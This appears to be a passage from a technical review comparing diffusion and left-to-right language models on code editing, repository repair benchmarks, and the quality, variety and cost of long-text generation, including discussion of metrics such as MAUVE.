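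| Undid the user's last change (lower is better) | 9.0% | 52.5% | 10.0% |
| Deleted valid code (lower is better) | 1.0% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

Diff Diffusion did better than the left-to-right model on four of the five measures, but some of the differences are tiny. The scores for edits across several lines are consistent with a test of 19 examples, in which case the lead would be one example. Part of the advantage also came from reinforcement learning. Before that training, Diff Diffusion left code unchanged in 89.2% of the cases where it should have, which is below the left-to-right model's score. Mercury-Coder is also a diffusion model and did poorly, which shows that diffusion alone doesn't make a model good at this task.

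On C3PO, a public test of the same kind, the left-to-right model was slightly more accurate, with 83.2% against 81.3%. In a live trial, programmers accepted 24.0% of Diff Diffusion's suggestions and 23.8% of the left-to-right model's. They accepted 9.6% more lines of code from Diff Diffusion, perhaps because its suggestions arrived sooner, after a median of 71 milliseconds instead of 116.

The left-to-right model in these tests had to regenerate the whole region around the cursor, including the unchanged lines, which accounts for much of its extra time.

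In *Introducing Mercury Edit 2*, Hasanaliyev and Shuttleworth report that users accept suggestions from Inception's newer diffusion model 48% more often than those from its predecessor. The new model is 27% more selective about what it shows, which would raise the acceptance rate even if its edits were no better. Inception claims higher quality than rival models on an average of four tests, three of which a language model judges.

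### Patches

Google's guide to DiffusionGemma describes left-to-right models as "stuck" with a token once they have generated it. That is true of their output, but not of a file they are working on. Coding agents built on left-to-right models routinely edit files with search-and-replace patches. The model writes the passage it wants to change, followed by the new version, and a program makes the substitution. To repair the prime test, it would write:

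```
search:   if n % k != 0:
replace:  if n % k == 0:
```

A patch can lengthen or shorten the code without disturbing the rest, so a missing token isn't a problem. The agent can also run the tests, read the error message and write another patch, whereas revision during generation happens before any such feedback exists. However, the model has to copy the old passage exactly, which uses tokens.

For existing code, the useful comparison is therefore between revising tokens inside a draft and issuing edits to it. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale, using their benchmark of programs with one planted error each. GPT-4.1 nano, a small left-to-right model from OpenAI, repaired 79.0% of the programs with patches and 80.2% by rewriting the whole function. Of the diffusion models, which made repairs in place, Dream repaired 77.6% and LLaDA with corrective training repaired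 72.5%. The diffusion models needed two runs of the network, each over the whole program, while the patches took a median of 30 much smaller runs. However, the models differ in much more than how they edit, and the benchmark favours in-place repair because its errors never change the program's length.

Diffusion models don't usually revise existing files in place. When a user gives DiffusionGemma a file to edit, the file is part of the prompt. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the network processes the prompt from left to right and stores the result, and only the new block of 256 tokens gets bidirectional context. Like Gemma 4, the model therefore has to write a new version of the code or a patch. It can revise only this new text, and only until the block containing it is finished.

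### Repairing whole repositories

Real repairs often involve finding the right file among hundreds. SWE-bench tests this with problems that users reported on GitHub. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) explains that a model solves a problem only if its patch passes hidden tests for the reported fault and doesn't break tests that passed before. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 Python problems that people have checked for clear descriptions and reliable tests.

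inclusionAI gives scores for LLaDA2.2-flash, its diffusion model with insertion and deletion, and for the left-to-right Ling-2.6-flash:

| Test | LLaDA2.2-flash | Ling-2.6-flash | Same agent software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.3% | 61.2% | No |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.1% | 31.9% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 25.0% | 33.7% | Yes |

The left-to-right model scores higher on all three. The agent software may explain part of the gap on Verified, but on Multilingual both models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the gap is still almost 9 points. Claude Code edits files by search and replace, so both models issued patches. LLaDA2.2-flash could revise only the wording of its own commands and reasoning, in blocks of 32 tokens.

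Patches may be a weak point for diffusion models. A patch fails if the search text differs from the file by a single character, and diffusion models had trouble with exact tool calls in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*. Revision should help, since a model could correct a misquoted line before sending the command, but inclusionAI reports no scores for these repairs with editing switched off.

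## The quality of long text

Researchers can test a program by running it, but they have no such test for an essay or a story, so they mostly rely on statistics, such as how predictable the text is, how varied its words are, and how closely a large collection of samples resembles human writing. Revision clearly helps small masked models by these measures, but the measures are much weaker evidence of whether a long document is coherent.

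### Writing without a prompt

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on ReMDM, their sampler, which blanks tokens it has already written and fills them in again. They compared a masked model with a left-to-right model of the same architecture, both trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each model wrote 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens without a prompt.

| Text | Steps | MAUVE | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
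|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 1.00 | 14.8 | 5.44 |
| Left to right | 1,024 | 0.760 | 12.1 | 5.22 |
| Plain masked diffusion | 1,024 | 0.042 | 51.3 | 5.46 |
| Plain masked diffusion | 4,096 | 0.035 | 50.9 | 5.45 |
| Masked diffusion with remasking | 1,024 | 0.403 | 28.6 | 5.38 |
| Masked diffusion with remasking | 2,048 | 0.610 | 22.8 | 5.30 |
| Masked diffusion with remasking | 4,096 | 0.656 | 17.6 | 5.20 |

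MAUVE is the main score, and higher is better. Generative perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model, GPT-2 Large, predicts the average token. Entropy is higher when a text's word choices are spread more evenly.

Errors from writing in parallel can't explain much of this gain. With 4,096 steps, the plain model fills one token every four steps on average, so it rarely fills two at once, yet it still scores only 0.035. But it fills positions in random order, which also produced poor results in the tests on code. Remasking may mainly repair errors caused by that order, which a left-to-right model doesn't make.

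The gain is also expensive. With 4,096 steps, the network processes every position 4,096 times, compared with once for a left-to-right model.

### What MAUVE measures

To compute MAUVE, a program uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, then sorts the human and generated texts into clusters of similar ones. Let P be the distribution of human texts over the clusters and Q the distribution of generated texts. The program mixes the two,

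R = αP + (1 − α)Q

and measures how far Q and P each diverge from R. The first divergence is large if the model writes things that people don't write, and the second is large if it fails to write things that people do. As α goes from 0 to 1, the two values, suitably rescaled, trace a curve. MAUVE is the area under it.

If half of the human texts are news reports and half are recipes, a model that writes excellent news reports but no recipes gets a low score, even if readers like every text it writes.

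Wang and colleagues preferred MAUVE because generative perplexity rewards repetition. A text that only repeated the word "love" had a perplexity of 1.5, far better than that of human writing. Reporting entropy as well exposes such extreme cases, but *Generative Frontiers* (2026) points out that even small differences in entropy can reverse the ranking of two methods.

MAUVE has weaknesses of its own:

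- **It may cover only part of a text.** *Learning from Context* (2026) computes it on at most 256 tokens per text, so the rest of a longer document has no effect on the score.
- **Scores from different experiments aren't comparable.** MDLM, the plain masked model in the table, scored about 0.01 in *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026). In *Consistent Diffusion Language Models* (2026), it scored 0.90 to 0.96 on the same kind of web text, because it received half of the tokens and only had to fill in the others.
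- **It is noisy.** In *Lost in Interpolation* (2026), MAUVE varied more between repeated runs than generative perplexity did, perhaps because the clustering involves chance.
- **It can miss errors.** *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) warns that MAUVE can improve while the generated texts still differ substantially from the distribution they should follow.

*Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) argues that nobody can "hack" MAUVE by tuning the sampler. That claim seems too strong, since Wang and colleagues found it critical to exclude the least likely tokens when sampling.

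The rise from 0.04 to 0.66 is much too large to be noise, and is good evidence that remasking makes a plain masked model's output more like human writing. But the score represents each text as a single vector, which probably captures topic and style better than consistency, so the score may hardly change if the last paragraph contradicts the first.

### One block at a time

The texts in that experiment were short enough for the model to keep all 1,024 tokens open to revision. When DiffusionGemma writes a 4,000-token answer, it can revise only the current block of 256 tokens, which is at most 6.4% of the text. The share is 0.8% for LLaDA's blocks of 32 and 0.4% for Nemotron Diffusion's blocks of 16.

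If DiffusionGemma writes an essay with 600 tokens to a page, page one ends in the third block and page five begins in the tenth. If an error in the opening argument becomes apparent on page five, the model can no longer revise page one and can only add a correction.

Larger blocks would help with long text, but Kuleshov and colleagues explain that developers often choose the block size that makes the best use of the hardware. Sizes range from dozens to thousands of tokens. LLaDA2.1's Multiple Block Editing can revise earlier blocks, but its clearest gains were in reasoning and coding.

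### Revising a whole draft

Ma, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion In Diffusion*, combined small blocks with revision of the whole text. Their model has 110 million parameters and works in two stages:

1. The model writes a draft of 1,024 tokens in blocks of four. The program records the probability of each token at the moment the model writes it.
2. The program blanks the tokens with the lowest recorded probabilities, up to half of the text. The model then fills the blanks again, treating the whole text as one block.

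Revision lowered generative perplexity from 27.4 to 21.9. An earlier model that writes in blocks of four reached only 25.0 with the same number of network runs, so the extra runs alone don't explain the improvement. Revision closed about 40% of the gap between the draft and the left-to-right model, which scored 14.1. For texts of 2,048 tokens, revision lowered perplexity from 25.1 to 20.6, and the left-to-right model scored 13.2.

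In the second stage, blocks of 4 or 16 tokens did not improve on the draft, significant gains began at 64, and the full 1,024 worked best. This is the most direct evidence that a model revises better when it can use and change more of the text.

Revision also depended on choosing the right tokens to replace. Blanking half of them at random raised perplexity to 30.3, and choosing them by the model's confidence in the finished draft raised it to 29.9. Ma and colleagues found that the model was overconfident about text it had already written. The model also needed training on whole texts, which made up 10% of its examples. Without those examples, revision raised perplexity from 28.0 to 32.0.

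The weak point is that Ma and colleagues report perplexity without any measure of variety. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* cautions that samplers that revise may lower perplexity by making the text less varied, and replacing the least probable words could easily have this effect. Wang and colleagues' results show the same loss of variety, with entropy falling from 5.38 to 5.20 as the number of steps rose.

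Counting network runs also greatly understates how much computation revision takes. Drafting took about 1,000 runs and revision about 500, but a drafting run covers four positions and a revision run covers 1,024. If the program reuses stored results for finished blocks, revision processes more than 100 times as many positions as drafting.

In *Diffusion Language Models*, Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) measured the computation that larger models used on school mathematics problems. LLaDA and Dream, which processed the whole answer at every step, needed more than 1,200 times as many operations as the left-to-right Qwen3-8B. Fast-dLLM v2, a diffusion model that writes in blocks, needed only 1.7 times as many. LLaDA and Dream don't revise in their basic form, but a model that kept a whole document open to revision would need extra computation for the same reason.

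Bertolani and colleagues also found that giving LLaDA and Dream more space for an answer did not reliably improve their scores. With one step per token, most scores on mathematics and code stopped improving or fell once the space exceeded 256 to 512 tokens. The extra length was probably the cause, because more steps kept raising those scores when the space was fixed at 1,024 tokens. However, these tasks need only short answers, so the result may reflect trouble with unused space rather than with writing long text.

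### Repetition and short answers

DiffusionGemma occasionally gets stuck repeating a word, as in "the the the". The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* attributes this to the small number of refinement steps, which makes generation less robust.

The fault was much more common before the model's training for speed. With a limit of 48 steps, the earlier version would start reasoning sensibly and then suddenly fall into a loop. Once it was repeating itself, its confidence in every token became very high, so the sampler's stopping rule treated the block as finished. A sampler that selects low-confidence tokens for revision would probably miss such a loop too. Later training removed most of these failures.

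Long output was also harder for the model to learn. After moderate fine-tuning it gave good short replies, but its longer reasoning often stuttered or looped until the model had trained for much longer.

DiffusionGemma's answers are also short, which Google DeepMind's team attributes to the final training stage. Left-to-right models, by contrast, often learn to reason at greater length during reinforcement learning.

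DiffusionGemma's answers are still shorter than Gemma 4's when it generates text from left to right with the same weights. About 63% of the difference in length remains with thinking on, and about 80% with thinking off. The short answers therefore come mainly from how Google DeepMind trained this model, and a diffusion model trained differently might write longer ones.

These figures come from tests of mathematics, science and code. None of the 20 benchmarks in the report's main comparison measures the quality of an essay or a story.

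### Variety and style

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in Text Generated by Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, compared ten diffusion models with ten left-to-right models of similar size, using 1,000 prompts from web text. They turned sentences and whole texts into vectors and measured two properties:

coherence = average similarity between neighbouring sentences

diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of texts

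On average, the diffusion models scored higher on both measures, so their texts flowed more smoothly from one sentence to the next and differed more from one another in meaning. But their entropy was lower, which means they used a narrower range of words and phrases.

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues trained eight small models on the same data, using methods that ranged from ordinary next-token prediction to full masked diffusion. The intermediate methods changed one or more parts of the training. All eight models generated text from left to right, and the researchers compared versions that predicted the next token equally well. The models trained with bidirectional context produced more coherent and more diverse text, while the other changes made little difference.

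Bidirectional context must have given the models this advantage by changing what they learned in training, because they never revised a token they had written and had no later text to use while writing.

The lower entropy came from LLaDA's rule of drawing tokens before choosing positions, which also narrowed the range of solutions in the reasoning tests. When Zhang and colleagues chose positions by this rule but then redrew the tokens, entropy returned to about the level of left-to-right writing. The rule affected diversity less consistently, increasing it on web text but reducing it on children's stories.

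The coherence score compares only neighbouring sentences, which limits its usefulness for long text. A story that repeated one sentence throughout would get a perfect score, and changing a character's name partway through a story might not lower its score at all.

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on the same children's stories and had each write 1,000 samples of 128 tokens. Nearly all of the left-to-right model's samples (99.8%) began with "Once". Only 3.3% of them began with five words that no other sample shared, compared with 93.4% of the masked model's samples.

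The masked model's stories were not necessarily more inventive. One begins "Mom asks. 'Yes, we can,' Anna and Ben say", which reads like the middle of a story, and Vicentino notes occasional grammatical errors. The two models scored nearly the same on measures of variety across the full text. The masked model also had 32% more parameters, a higher starting temperature and a penalty for repetition, and the experiment trained each kind of model only once.

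Other comparisons found less variety in text from diffusion models. In *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026), texts from the paper's own diffusion models overlapped more with one another (scores of about 0.30 to 0.40) than texts from a left-to-right model trained on the same data (0.23). *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) reports that UDLM, a uniform diffusion model that can revise, produced predictable text with limited variety. Diffusion therefore has no consistent effect on variety, which depends heavily on the training and sampler.

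*Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) compared the style of LLaDA's text with that of the left-to-right LLaMA on 2,000 samples. LLaDA's text was close to human writing in how predictable it was and how much that predictability varied, so detectors designed for left-to-right models often missed it. Text can match human writing on these statistics without being well written.

### Readers, outlines and second drafts

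Automatic scores can't show which texts people prefer to read. Wang, Ma and Zhang and their colleagues all relied on such scores, and Vicentino lists the lack of human evaluation among the study's gaps. *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) instead has a language model rate each text from 0 to 100 for quality and coherence. This is closer to reading the text, but the ratings may not match people's preferences.

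None of these experiments compares revision with planning and redrafting by a left-to-right model. Such a model can write an outline, then a full draft, then a second draft with the whole first draft in its context. If page five of the first draft undermines page one, the model can change the opening in the second.

Redrafting also compares well with diffusion on computation. To write a second draft of a 4,000-token essay, the network processes 4,000 new positions. A diffusion model that can revise any part of the essay processes 4,000 positions at every step, so one refinement step takes roughly as much computation as a second draft, though the step finishes much sooner.

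DiffusionGemma can outline and redraft too. An outline of twenty 12-token headings takes 240 tokens, which fits in one block, so the model could revise the whole outline before writing the essay. For a single user, it also writes nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4, even when Gemma 4 uses its own method of speeding up generation, so it could produce almost five drafts in the time Gemma 4 takes to write one of the same length.

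It is an open question whether those drafts would be better. Researchers could test this with DiffusionGemma, which has public weights and can generate text either way. They could run it both ways with the same prompts and the same amount of time, allow outlining and redrafting in both cases, and ask readers to choose between the results without knowing how each was written.
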